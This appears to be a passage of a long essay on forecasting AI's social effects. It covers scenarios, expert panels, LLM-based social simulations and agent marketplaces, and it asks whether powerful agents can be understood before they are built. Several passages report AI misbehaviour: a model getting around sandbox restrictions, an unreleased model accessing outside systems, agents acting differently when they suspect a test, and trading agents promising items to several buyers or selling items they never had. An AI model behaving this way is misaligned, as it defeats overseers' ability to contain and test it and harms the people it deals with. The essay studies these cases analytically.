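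Todd attributes many of the errors to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new one, but the faster rate continued. The errors are therefore not independent, because one mistake about the pace of progress could produce most of them.

"Almost everyone" is also too strong for forecasts made about a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts for three other benchmarks were also fairly close. The main exception was Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, where the median was 20 percentage points too low.

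### Right about jobs, wrong about AI

Todd and most other forecasters did not expect large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. They include many of the people who most underestimated what AI could do. Some of these people may have been right because they also overestimated how much a given level of capability would affect the economy.

Suppose the percentage fall in employment due to agents is the product of three numbers: the share of work agents can do, the share of that work firms give them, and the share of the saved time that firms use to reduce staff. If agents can do 60% of the work, firms hand over 10% of that, and a fifth of the saved time goes to reducing staff, employment falls by 1.2%. A forecaster who assumed the same staff reductions, but thought that agents could do only 20% of the work and that firms would hand over 30% of that, would also have predicted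 1.2%. If firms later hand over 30%, employment falls by 3.6%, three times what that forecaster predicted.

Benchmark scores don't measure how much time a chatbot will save workers or how they will use that time. In controlled experiments, chatbots often raised productivity by more than 15%, but in the Danish surveys, users in ordinary jobs saved 2.8% of their hours. Of these users, 85% spent the saved time on other tasks.

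Revenue is a better guide to adoption because somebody has to pay, but it is a poor guide to social effects. A shop can buy a refund agent and keep all its clerks. Revenue also understates growth in use when prices fall. If the price of handling a refund halves while agents handle three times as many, the seller's revenue grows by only half. Revenue cannot show whether customers have started sharing stories that fool the agent.

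### Scenarios

A scenario is a connected sequence of events based on assumptions about what drives them, usually without a probability for each event. Its main advantage is that it can include responses that a list of separate forecasts would leave out, such as governments reacting to a new model and companies reacting to the governments.

The best-known recent example is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI speeds up AI research and progress becomes very fast. It predicted that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic's actual figure was about $65 billion. Overall, Todd writes, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. The scenario described the path its authors thought most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast, so they expected events would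 probably move somewhat more slowly.

Adding detail to a scenario makes it more persuasive but less likely to come true. A story of ten steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, has about an 11% chance of happening exactly as written ($0.8^{10}$). Such a story can still be useful, since a shop can prepare for a wave of fraudulent refund requests without knowing the month it will come. But readers will be overconfident if they expect a story to come true just because it is more likely than any other.

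A rival view assumes that even very capable AI will spread through society slowly, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare this view with *AI 2027* and argue that a middle ground is hard to find. The two views make different assumptions about how AI's abilities lead to effects on society, so rapid progress on benchmarks does not settle which is right. Data on hiring and on how firms use agents are more relevant, and so far they fit slow diffusion better, though they do not show that diffusion will stay slow.

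### A panel on European AI rules

A Delphi panel gathers judgements on questions about the future that have no single correct answer, such as which rules Europe should have for AI. In the classic form, the organisers send experts an anonymous questionnaire, report the answers back to them, and let them revise their views over several rounds until they approach a consensus. A Policy Delphi instead aims to bring out disagreements and the range of options.

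*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila et al., December 2025) reports a Policy Delphi on European AI governance conducted in 2024. Of the 203 experts invited, 29 took part. The first round had 22 respondents and the second had 19, with 12 people answering both. Nearly all respondents were from academia, think tanks or policymaking, and only two in the first round and one in the second were from industry. The experts rated how likely and how desirable several statements about the future were, using five-point scales.

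The main finding is a gap between what the experts considered desirable and what they considered likely. While 86% of respondents thought robust instruments of global AI governance by the end of the decade were desirable, only 28% thought they were likely. The experts also favoured a larger role for citizens but doubted that it would happen. Of the respondents, 81% thought AI would probably develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up.

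In the second round, Ojanen and colleagues asked what would keep the EU's AI Act useful as the technology changes. The experts gave the most weight to resources for enforcement, which 84% rated as important, and the least to regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out new systems under supervision. They rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation by 80% to 10%.

In a panel this small, one person's answer can change a finding. Ojanen and colleagues call agreement above 80% a high consensus, and 18 of the 22 panelists (81%) agreed on the pace of AI. If one of them had answered differently, agreement would have been 77%, a medium consensus. A panel with more members from industry might also have rated self-regulation higher, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

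The study also departed from the standard Delphi method. New people joined in the second round, and nobody received the full first-round results or had to revise an earlier answer, so the study cannot show whether the experts would have changed their minds after seeing each other's arguments. Its forecasts are hard to score, because "likely" doesn't specify a probability and there is no agreed test for "too fast for governments to keep up". The answers are better evidence of what these experts wanted and feared in 2024 than of what will happen. Their expectation that governments would not severely restrict large models on safety grounds has held up so far.

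### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Ojanen and colleagues suggest that talk of an "AI race" contributes to the gap between what experts want and what they expect. People are less likely to treat a rule as a real option if they think it would make them lose the race. A policymaker who hears that such rules are unlikely may not propose them, which makes the forecast more likely to come true. Similarly, firms that expect agents to replace junior staff may stop training those staff before any agent can do their work.

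Other forecasts undermine themselves. Suppose that without any forecast, 12% of the computer science graduates of 2030 would be unemployed. Suppose also that each percentage point in a widely believed forecast $f$ puts off enough students to lower the actual rate $u$ by half a point:

$$u=12-\tfrac12 f .$$

A forecast of 12% then leads to an actual rate of 6% and looks badly wrong, even though the rate would have been 12% if nobody had heard the forecast. Only a forecast of 8% comes true. To find that number, the forecaster has to know how students respond to forecasts, which is as hard to predict as how they respond to agents.

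A Brier score would penalise a warning that worked. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance to a wave of refund fraud and shops prevent it because of the warning, the forecaster gets a penalty of 0.36, while a colleague who said 10% and helped nobody gets only 0.01. Forecasters can partly fix this by making conditional forecasts, for instance 60% if shops leave their agents unchanged and 15% if they add a delay before each refund. Shops can then see how much the delay is expected to reduce the risk. But they can choose only one option, so nobody can score the other forecast.

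## Simulating societies to anticipate effects

A social simulation is a computer model of many interacting people or agents. Researchers can use one to run the same month twice, once with a shop delaying its refunds and once without, which they can't do with a real shop. In older models, researchers wrote rules for how each simulated person behaves. Many now use LLMs instead, because an LLM can take a description of a person and a situation and respond in words.

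In these simulations, LLMs stand in for people, such as customers who might learn to deceive a refund agent, or for LLM agents that companies plan to deploy. An LLM can only imitate a person, but a simulated shopping agent can run on the same model and scaffold as the real one, which partly solves the problem of making the simulation realistic.

The same result can therefore be an error in a simulation of people and a finding in a simulation of LLM agents. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares LLM agents with the people in a market experiment published in 2011. Sellers with at least one customer served an average of about 1.5 to 1.6 customers when people played and 2.5 to 4 when LLMs did. This crowding onto fewer sellers is an error if the LLMs are meant to represent people, but it is useful evidence for someone who plans to let LLM agents do the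 buying, since those agents may crowd in the same way.

### A thousand people and their simulated copies

The most detailed evidence on simulated people comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed 1,052 US adults for around two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes, played economic games for money, and took part in five experiments. To simulate a participant, the researchers gave an LLM (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study) the interview transcript in its prompt and told it to answer as that person would. They left out survey questions that overlapped with the interview.

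People do not always agree with themselves. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated 79.5% of their answers. Normalised accuracy allows for this:

$$\text{normalised accuracy}=\frac{\text{simulation's agreement with the person}}{\text{person's agreement with themselves two weeks later}}.$$

The simulations based on interviews matched 69.4% of the answers, so their normalised accuracy is about 87%. But the study became known for a figure of 85%, which *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) still quotes.

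Both figures make the simulations seem closer to perfect than they are, because always giving the sample's most common answer, without knowing anything about the individual, matches 59.3% of answers, a normalised accuracy of 75%. The last column of the table measures progress from that baseline.

| Information about each person | Answers matched | Normalised accuracy | Progress from commonest answer to self-agreement |
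|---|---|---|---|
| None (always the commonest answer) | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics, such as age, race and politics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Many simulations give the model only demographics, which add almost nothing here, whereas interviews add a great deal. Most of that benefit remains when the researchers delete 80% of the transcript.

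To forecast an effect, however, a simulation must predict how people respond to a change. In the five experiments, simulated effect sizes correlated strongly with real ones ($r=0.92$ with interviews and surveys combined), but with only five experiments, the usual 95% interval for such a correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.99. The simulations also exaggerated the effects, by a median factor of 4.9 with the richest information and 8.2 with demographics alone. The number of participants a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher planning for an effect 4.9 times too large would recruit about a twenty-fourth of the people required.

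Interviews did not help the simulations predict choices in the economic games. None of the simulations did better than assuming that everyone makes the average choice, and the simulated players came closer than real ones to maximising their earnings. This makes the simulations less promising for a shop that wants to forecast refund fraud, because deciding whether to lie for $54.04 is more like playing an economic game than answering an opinion survey.

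### Guns, a basic income and a hurricane

*Exploring Large Language Model Agents for Piloting Social Experiments* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated people who interact with each other, whereas Park and colleagues' answered alone. Each agent had a profile, emotions, a memory and a ranked list of needs, which led it to work, shop, travel and message friends. The researchers tried to reproduce known findings on three subjects.

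In the polarisation simulation, the agents started with moderate opinions on gun control. When they received only messages that agreed with them, 52% became more extreme, compared with 39% when they talked with friends. When they received only opposing messages, 89% became more moderate and the other 11% changed sides. Piao and colleagues compared these results with an unresolved debate rather than with data, and some of the research they cite points the other way. Like-minded sources on Facebook are "prevalent but not polarizing", according to the title of one cited paper, and exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation, according to another.

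In a simulation of basic income, agents modelled on the residents of a US city received $1,000 a month. They consumed more and became less depressed, as people did in a real American experiment. But the comparison covered only the direction of these changes, which most people would have guessed without a simulation.

The hurricane is the only case they compared numerically with real data. They simulated nine days in Columbia, South Carolina, around the landfall of Hurricane Dorian in 2019, and added the storm by changing the description of the surroundings in the agents' prompts. The number of visits the agents made fell and recovered much as it did in real location data, with an average error of 12.73%. The location data were proprietary, and the researchers checked that LLMs could not retrieve them, so the model had probably not memorised them. But the 12.73% error is hard to judge without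 the error of a simple rule for comparison, such as assuming that most trips stop for three days.

### Taking the first offer

When the LLMs in a simulation represent deployed LLM agents, they don't need to resemble people. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, simulates a market in which assistant agents buy for customers and service agents sell for businesses. The agents search, exchange messages, make offers and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors.

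A customer's benefit from an order is

$$U=V\cdot F-P,$$

where $P$ is the price, $V$ is twice the average price of what the customer wants, and $F$ is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Suppose a customer wants flautas, which cost $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music. Paying $10 at a suitable restaurant is worth $12 to the customer ($22 − $10), while paying $9 at one without music is worth −$9. An agent that considers only the price can therefore leave its customer worse off than if it had bought nothing.

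When the search tool returned the top three matches, the best agents came close to the ideal result. But every model strongly favored the first offer it received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10-fold to 30-fold advantage over answering third. In the mildest case, GPT-4.1 buying from contractors chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a 4.5-fold advantage that falls below that range.

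The total benefit to customers also fell when the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three. It dropped by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that this is connected to the agents' tendency to accept early offers, because a longer list contains more unsuitable businesses and an early offer is therefore more likely to be a bad one.

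Bansal and colleagues warn that this bias could start a race among businesses to answer faster instead of improving what they sell. Suppose three restaurants share 100 orders a day and earn $3 on each. The fastest gets 80 orders and the others get 10 each. If a slow restaurant becomes the fastest by paying $60 a day for a quicker system, it earns $210 more a day from orders, or $150 after paying for the system. Once all three have bought the system, each averages about 33 orders and pays $60 a day, and the food is no better. This race did not happen in the simulation, because, as the researchers acknowledge, the agents did not learn from earlier rounds. The simulation measured the bias, and the researchers inferred how businesses would respond.

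The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and the bias may not persist in newer ones.

### Markets with a history

Newer simulations keep a record of past events. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), sellers choose both the true and the advertised quality of their goods, and buyers and sellers remember earlier rounds and can adapt.

In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran second-hand markets in which 100 agents traded for 30 simulated days, with goods and prices taken from eBay listings. They then copied each market on day 30, gave 20 of the agents a different model or different instructions, and ran each copy for another week. Because all the copies of a market had the same past, comparing them comes close to a comparison that is impossible in a real economy, where a change happens only once.

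With ordinary instructions, all five models tested tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer, and all did so more often when they also had sales targets and deadlines. Telling the agents to exploit other traders raised the share of their completed sales with a missing item or an overstated condition from 15.4% to 33.4%. Their average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33, mostly from selling items they had never had.

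Wang and colleagues ran each combination of market, model and instructions only once, so the differences between individual models may partly reflect chance. The double promises also depend on the market's rules, under which accepting an offer does not reserve the item. Designers of such a platform could rerun the saved markets with automatic reservations to see what the agents do instead.

### Real agents, real belongings

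In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents spent a week buying and selling real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Each employee had a short interview beforehand, and no human approved the deals. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market without real exchanges. In two of them, it randomly gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides. The participants were volunteers from an AI company, so their satisfaction may not be typical. Still, a market with invented customers could have shown the price difference,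 but not that the people who got worse deals didn't notice.

A much larger population of agents appeared in January 2026 on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) collected 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from its first 12 days. Half of the posts that drew comments got their first within about 34 seconds, but most comments replied only to the original post, and long exchanges were rare. The language was very repetitive. Some agents also published passwords and access keys, a direct effect that a simulation can easily miss if its agents have no real secrets to leak.

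Early simulations had suggested a livelier society than the one on Moltbook. In a well-known 2023 experiment, 25 agents in a simulated town organised social events and formed relationships. *Form Without Function* (2026) attributes the difference to the set-up, since researchers give simulated agents goals, memory and a social context, while agents on Moltbook typically had a minimal loop of instructions and no memory from one session to the next. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, also conclude that large numbers and frequent contact are not enough to make agents behave like a society.

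Moltbook is an imperfect benchmark because it is unclear how much of the activity came from agents acting on their own. Activity peaked during American and European business hours, which suggests that people often prompted the posts. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) examines a dataset of 90,704 active agents, but the dataset does not record which model each agent used, so nobody can build a matching simulation and check whether it produces the same behaviour.

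### Making simulations comparable

Simulations are often just as hard to compare with one another. If agents hoard goods in one simulated economy and spend freely in another, the cause could be the model, the prompt, the memory or the rules of the economy. Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Reimagining Agent-Based Modeling with Large Language Model Agents via Shachi*, try to solve this with a standard design. Shachi, their framework, divides an agent into four parts: an LLM, a configuration that gives it an identity, a memory, and tools. It also standardises how agents connect to their surroundings. At each step $t$, agent $i$ receives an observation $O_t^i$ and chooses an action, and the environment then updates its state $E_t$:

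$$A_t^i\sim\pi(\,\cdot\mid O_t^i,M_t^i;\,C^i),\qquad E_{t+1}=T(E_t,A_t^1,\dots,A_t^N).$$

Here $M_t^i$ is the agent's memory, $C^i$ its configuration, $\pi$ the process by which the LLM chooses, and $T$ the rules of the simulated world. Agents interact only through the environment, so a researcher can move an agent to another world, or remove its memory, without rebuilding everything else.

Kuroki and colleagues did this with tasks adapted from earlier studies. In an auction, an agent built for solving analogies, with no memory or tools, got 62% of the score of the agent designed for the auction. An agent with all the parts got 99%. A researcher who had tested only the first agent might have blamed the LLM for the low score, which was mainly due to the missing memory.

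One test of Shachi against the real world simulated share trading during the US tariff announcements of April 2025. Agents traded a chemical stock and a technology stock in four versions of the simulation, each with more information than the last. In the fullest version, which included daily news, agents were keener to sell the chemical stock. Real chemical shares did fall further, by 16% to 20%, compared with 7% to 16% for similar technology companies.

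Kuroki and colleagues say this establishes the method's external validity, but the evidence is too weak for that. They compared the agents' buy and sell orders with changes in real prices, and the two matched only on which of two stocks did worse. Chance alone would produce that match half the time. The other three versions of the agent ranked the stocks in the opposite order. Comparing the four versions helps show what each part of the agent contributes, but someone forecasting the market on 1 April would not have known which one to rely on.

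### Can anyone trust the results?

Researchers disagree about how useful simulations of people are. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis et al., 2025) argues that known problems, such as bias and a lack of variety in the answers, can be addressed, and that simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies. In a critical review of generative social simulations, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) object that LLMs may worsen an old weakness of social simulation, because LLMs are opaque and researchers often validate the simulations by asking whether the behaviour looks believable.

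Plausible behaviour is a weak test of a simulation, because LLMs learn from human writing and can produce believable behaviour even when their forecasts are wrong. In Piao and colleagues' study, 35 people rated the plausibility of the agents' daily behaviour at 6.65 out of 10, but a plausible day of commuting and shopping is little evidence that the agents would respond correctly to a basic income.

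The two sides disagree less about the evidence than about how people will use it. When a simulation serves as a pilot study, a real experiment follows and can correct it, so exaggerated effects mostly waste time and money. A government that skipped the experiment would have no such correction. Even some papers that support the method, such as *Beyond Static Responses* (Haase and Pokutta, 2025), call for robust validation protocols.

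Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025), in *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, raise a different objection, which is that most simulations have fixed tasks and rules, whereas people in a society change their surroundings and are then affected by those changes. Refund fraud would develop this way. Customers share a story that works, the shop adds a delay, customers invent a story about urgent need, and the shop's supplier retrains the model. A simulation with fixed rules can show the first step but not the rest. Chen and colleagues want to let agents and environments evolve together and to treat unpredictability as a feature.

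The objection applies to most of the indirect effects people want to anticipate, including the race for speed that the Microsoft simulation could not show. But the proposed remedy makes validation harder, because a simulation whose agents can invent new institutions has many more ways to go wrong, and researchers may have no real outcome to compare it with. The paper offers a research agenda but no evidence that open-ended simulations forecast better. Markets with a history, like those of Wang and colleagues, are a more cautious step, because the agents' past can affect what they do while the rules stay fixed enough to check.

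### Predicting a result before anyone knows it

A convincing test would be to predict the result of a real intervention before anyone knows it. Reproducing a past result is weaker evidence because the LLM may have read about it in training, and because researchers can adjust prompts until the simulation matches. Using unpublished data, like the location records for the hurricane, avoids only the first problem. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* reports correctly predicting the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, but on types of survey that the model had seen in training.

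For the refund shop, the test could work like this:

1. The shop simulates its customers with and without a one-day delay before refunds.
2. It publishes the predicted change in wrong refunds, with a range, along with a forecast from its fraud staff and the simple forecast that nothing will change.
3. It introduces the delay in half of its regions, chosen at random. Choosing individual customers would not work as well, because customers in both groups could share stories with each other.
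4. After several months, it compares the regions and sees which forecast was closest.

One correct prediction would prove little. If the simulation predicts only whether fraud will rise or fall, random guesses would pass five tests in a row one time in 32. The size of the change is much harder to guess, and it is also what the simulations of Park and colleagues predicted worst.

Forecasts are easier to test for markets of agents. Before Project Deal began, a researcher could have simulated the market using the employees' interviews, recorded the predicted number of deals and their prices, and later compared them with the results of the real week. Since the same agents would have traded in both, the forecast might well have been accurate. It would have been harder to predict what the employees did next, such as whether those with weaker agents would ever notice and demand better ones.

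This kind of test is possible only for changes that are safe enough to try. A shop can check a forecast by delaying refunds in half of its regions, but nobody should release a dangerous agent to check one. For such agents, the best available evidence would be how well the simulation predicted the effects of smaller interventions, though it might be less accurate for them.

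## Must understanding come before building?

Xi and colleagues asked researchers to understand powerful agents before developing them, but they barely argued for doing things in that order. The argument they need has four premises:

1. Capable agents could do grave or irreversible harm.
2. Preventing that harm requires reliable prediction of what the agents will do.
3. Reliable prediction requires knowing the mechanism behind their behaviour.
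4. People can get that knowledge before they build the agents.

The conclusion is that people should build such agents only once they understand them. If the first three premises were true and the last were false, the conclusion would be that nobody should build the agents at all, because nobody could prevent the harm.

### How much harm?

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an agent with superhuman skill at persuasion or programming, and a drive to preserve itself, could cause an irreversible loss of human control. They do not know how likely this is, so they appeal to the precautionary principle, which says that people should carefully evaluate an extreme risk of unknown likelihood before taking it. This argument does not cover the refund agent, because a shop can survive the agent's mistakes and reverse most of them.

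They argue partly that nobody has proved such scenarios impossible, which is a weak argument because the same is true of countless imaginary disasters. They also cite experiments in which models deceived people, and surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of catastrophe from superintelligence above 10%. This evidence doesn't yield a reliable probability, but it is enough to support a premise about what capable agents *could* do.

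### Limits instead of prediction

A shop that caps refunds at $100 in its refund tool's code knows the most it can lose per refund without predicting what the agent will do. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes the same approach on a larger scale. Aircraft and nuclear reactors are too complex for anyone to calculate every path to an accident, but engineers have kept deaths low by adding redundant equipment, procedures and training so that one failure does not spread.

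Unlike a reactor, an agent pursuing a task may search for gaps in its containment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that got around its sandbox restrictions. Suppose three barriers each fail 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. But if an agent clever enough to pass the first barrier has an even chance of passing each of the others, all three fail 0.25% of the time, 2,500 times as often. Prevention therefore still requires some prediction, but only of whether the agent can and would get around its limits.

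### Medicines that nobody could explain

Regulators often approve medicines without knowing how they work. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved lithium for mania in 1970 and metformin for diabetes in 1994, and researchers still debate the mechanisms of both. Trials had shown how many patients improved and how many had side effects, which gave doctors the predictions they needed.

A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957 without establishing that it was safe in pregnancy, and more than 10,000 children were born with malformations. In 1998 the FDA approved the drug for a complication of leprosy, with strict controls to prevent pregnancy. Researchers didn't identify the protein through which it causes malformations until 2010. Regulators had to know who was at risk to make the drug safe to use, but they didn't have to know how it caused the harm.

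So prediction does not always require a known mechanism. But trial results are a good guide only if later patients resemble those in the trial and the drug stays the same. It also matters that one patient's bad reaction does not harm thousands of others. A shop that keeps the same model and releases its agent in stages roughly meets these conditions. The developer of a powerful agent may not, because each new version is in effect a new drug and a single failure could be catastrophic.

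Another problem with the analogy is that an agent, unlike a drug, may recognise that it is in a trial, and the evidence suggests that this can change what it does. Patients also know that they are in a trial, but researchers deal with this by giving some of them a placebo and not telling anyone who received what.

Suppose an agent misbehaves at rate $q$ when it believes it is in a test and at rate $r$ when it does not. If it suspects a test in a share $d$ of test runs and a share $e$ of real ones, then

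$$\text{rate in tests}=dq+(1-d)r,\qquad \text{rate in real use}=eq+(1-e)r.$$

With $q=0$, $r=5\%$, $d=90\%$ and $e=1\%$, the agent misbehaves in 0.5% of test runs and 4.95% of real ones. Running more tests would make the estimate of the 0.5% rate more precise, but wouldn't bring it closer to 4.95%.

Volkswagen designed the software in its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and clean up the exhaust only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, without needing to understand the software. But by then Volkswagen had sold about 11 million of the cars.

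An agent can pass a test misleadingly without recognising that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues describe goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns a goal that produces good behaviour in training and testing but different behaviour afterwards. For powerful agents, some knowledge of the mechanism behind their behaviour therefore seems necessary, though much less than a full explanation. Evaluators mainly need to establish whether good behaviour depends on conditions that will change after the test.

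### Collingridge's dilemma

The premise that this knowledge is available before building is the hardest to defend. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes and discusses a dilemma that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can still control a technology but do not know enough about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. Once the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". For example, a shop can easily cancel a planned refund agent, but it does not yet know what customers will do to the agent. After running the agent for two years, the shop knows, but it may have dismissed the clerks who could take over.

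Collingridge was writing about social consequences, which nobody could predict from a model's internals even with perfect interpretability. The internals pose a separate problem because they do not exist until training creates them. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that AI is "grown more than designed" and that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company.

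The dilemma is less severe when a new technology causes harm in familiar ways, which *Social Control of Technological Risks* says is often the case: "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements." For example, a developer can estimate a data centre's electricity use before building it. But the article lists AI among the technologies that are hard to govern because they are loosely defined, and it predicts more trouble where the harm depends on how people respond.

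The article also describes a pause in research in the 1970s, when biologists suspended some experiments with recombinant DNA, assessed the danger, and resumed under tighter laboratory rules. No catastrophe followed, but the article allows that this may have been due to either good judgement or luck, because the risk was so poorly understood.

Collingridge himself recommended choosing technologies that are corrigible, meaning that people can discover and fix mistakes quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. A single agent looks very corrigible because a shop can rewrite its prompt in an afternoon, but the industry that trains the underlying models shows most of these warning signs. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro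 Socio-Technical Regime*, therefore argues that governance should begin with finance and infrastructure, before society comes to depend on them.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, seems to make advance knowledge impossible. It concerns properties of what programs do, rather than of their code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for *every* program whether it has the property.

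The proof is short for a property like "files a return without consent". Suppose a checker could detect this property in any program. For any program $M$, one could write an agent that runs $M$ in isolation and, if $M$ finishes, files a return without consent. The checker's result for this agent would show whether $M$ finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

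The theorem still allows people to prove things about one particular program, use a checker that sometimes returns "unknown", or write programs in a form that is easy to check. For example, if the return tool's code won't run without a recorded confirmation, a short proof covers every model that could call it.

Rice's theorem also does not strictly apply to an agent with a fixed context window and a limit of 30 actions, because such an agent always stops, and in principle someone could try every input. In practice, there are too many inputs to try. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, and building the agent does not reduce that number. The theorem therefore gives no reason to deploy an agent before understanding it.

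### Learning by deploying

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, discussed a draughts program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of learning. He allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they could make, but worried that they would do so too late, like a driver who reacts to a wall after hitting it. He concluded that understanding should develop "pari passu", or in step, with a machine's performance, which is a weaker demand than understanding the machine before building it.

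OpenAI argues that much of the understanding has to come from use. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, proposed deploying successively more powerful systems so that people could learn and institutions could adapt while the stakes were fairly low. *How we think about safety and alignment* states the assumption behind this approach, which is that progress is continuous, so people can learn from the current system how to make the next one safe. If progress comes in a sudden jump instead, the only option is to practise beforehand with unusual caution.

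OpenAI presents its delayed release of GPT-2 in 2019 as an example of the second outlook. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes this in The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, saying that GPT-2's gradual release already followed the approach of learning in stages. If Brundage is right, developers can deploy gradually without being less cautious.

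An experience that OpenAI reported in July 2026 supports this argument. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI saw failures that its existing tests had missed and that nobody had anticipated from theory. It paused access, built new tests and monitoring from the failures, and then restored limited access.

But this way of learning depends on surviving the mistakes. Wiener argued that if machines one day controlled nuclear weapons and had to learn from real wars, humanity would probably be "already wiped out" by the time they had learned enough.

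Gradual deployment also relies on developers to stop in time. In 2023 OpenAI promised to change its plans significantly if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares this to an imagined ExxonMobil pledge to do whatever environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The promise did have some substance. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 to strengthen safeguards. But by then an unreleased model had already accessed outside systems during a test.

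### Building a predictor instead

Bengio and colleagues would rather build Scientist AI, a proposed system with no goals of its own, than an agent. Its world model would generate theories to explain data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions and give each answer a probability. Scientists could use it for research, and developers could use it to check each action an agent proposes.

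A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), gives the idea a mathematical form. From a dataset $D$, the predictor $Q$ learns to estimate the probability that a statement $y$ is true in a context $x$:

$$Q(y\mid x)\approx P(y\mid x,D).$$

Two features of the training should prevent the predictor from developing goals. First, the data separate facts from claims. For example, "the shop owes me a refund" becomes "a customer wrote that the shop owes a refund", so the predictor has to explain the claim rather than imitate it. Second, training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world.

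A guardrail then compares the predicted probability of harm if the system acts, $p_1$, with the probability if it abstains, $p_0$. It blocks the action when

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}>\alpha .$$

If a proposed action raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the difference is about 2.3. A threshold of $\alpha=2$ would block the action, and $\alpha=3$ would allow it.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that this pattern is rare among possible predictors and that nothing in the training favours it. This is the best attempt to show that we can have the relevant knowledge before building, because the argument relies on the design of the training rather than on the finished network.

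However, the paper specifies what separating facts from claims must achieve without giving a finished algorithm for doing it. The proof also does not cover misuse or honest mistakes caused by missing data, and people could still put the predictor inside an agent. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

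### Preparing without predicting

Anticipatory governance is a reply to Collingridge that does not require accurate forecasts. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), by the political scientist David Guston, defines it as a capacity, spread through society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". It combines public engagement with foresight, which explores several possible futures, and integration, which brings social questions into laboratory work.

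Guston developed the approach largely for nanotechnology. *Anticipatory Governance* (Guston, 2011) describes a centre at Arizona State University that held dialogues with the public, policymakers and businesses, and worked with laboratories to make researchers reflect on their work. For a refund agent, the equivalent would be to bring clerks and customers together with the developer while the design could still change. They might foresee that people would share stories that fool the agent, even if they could not say how often.

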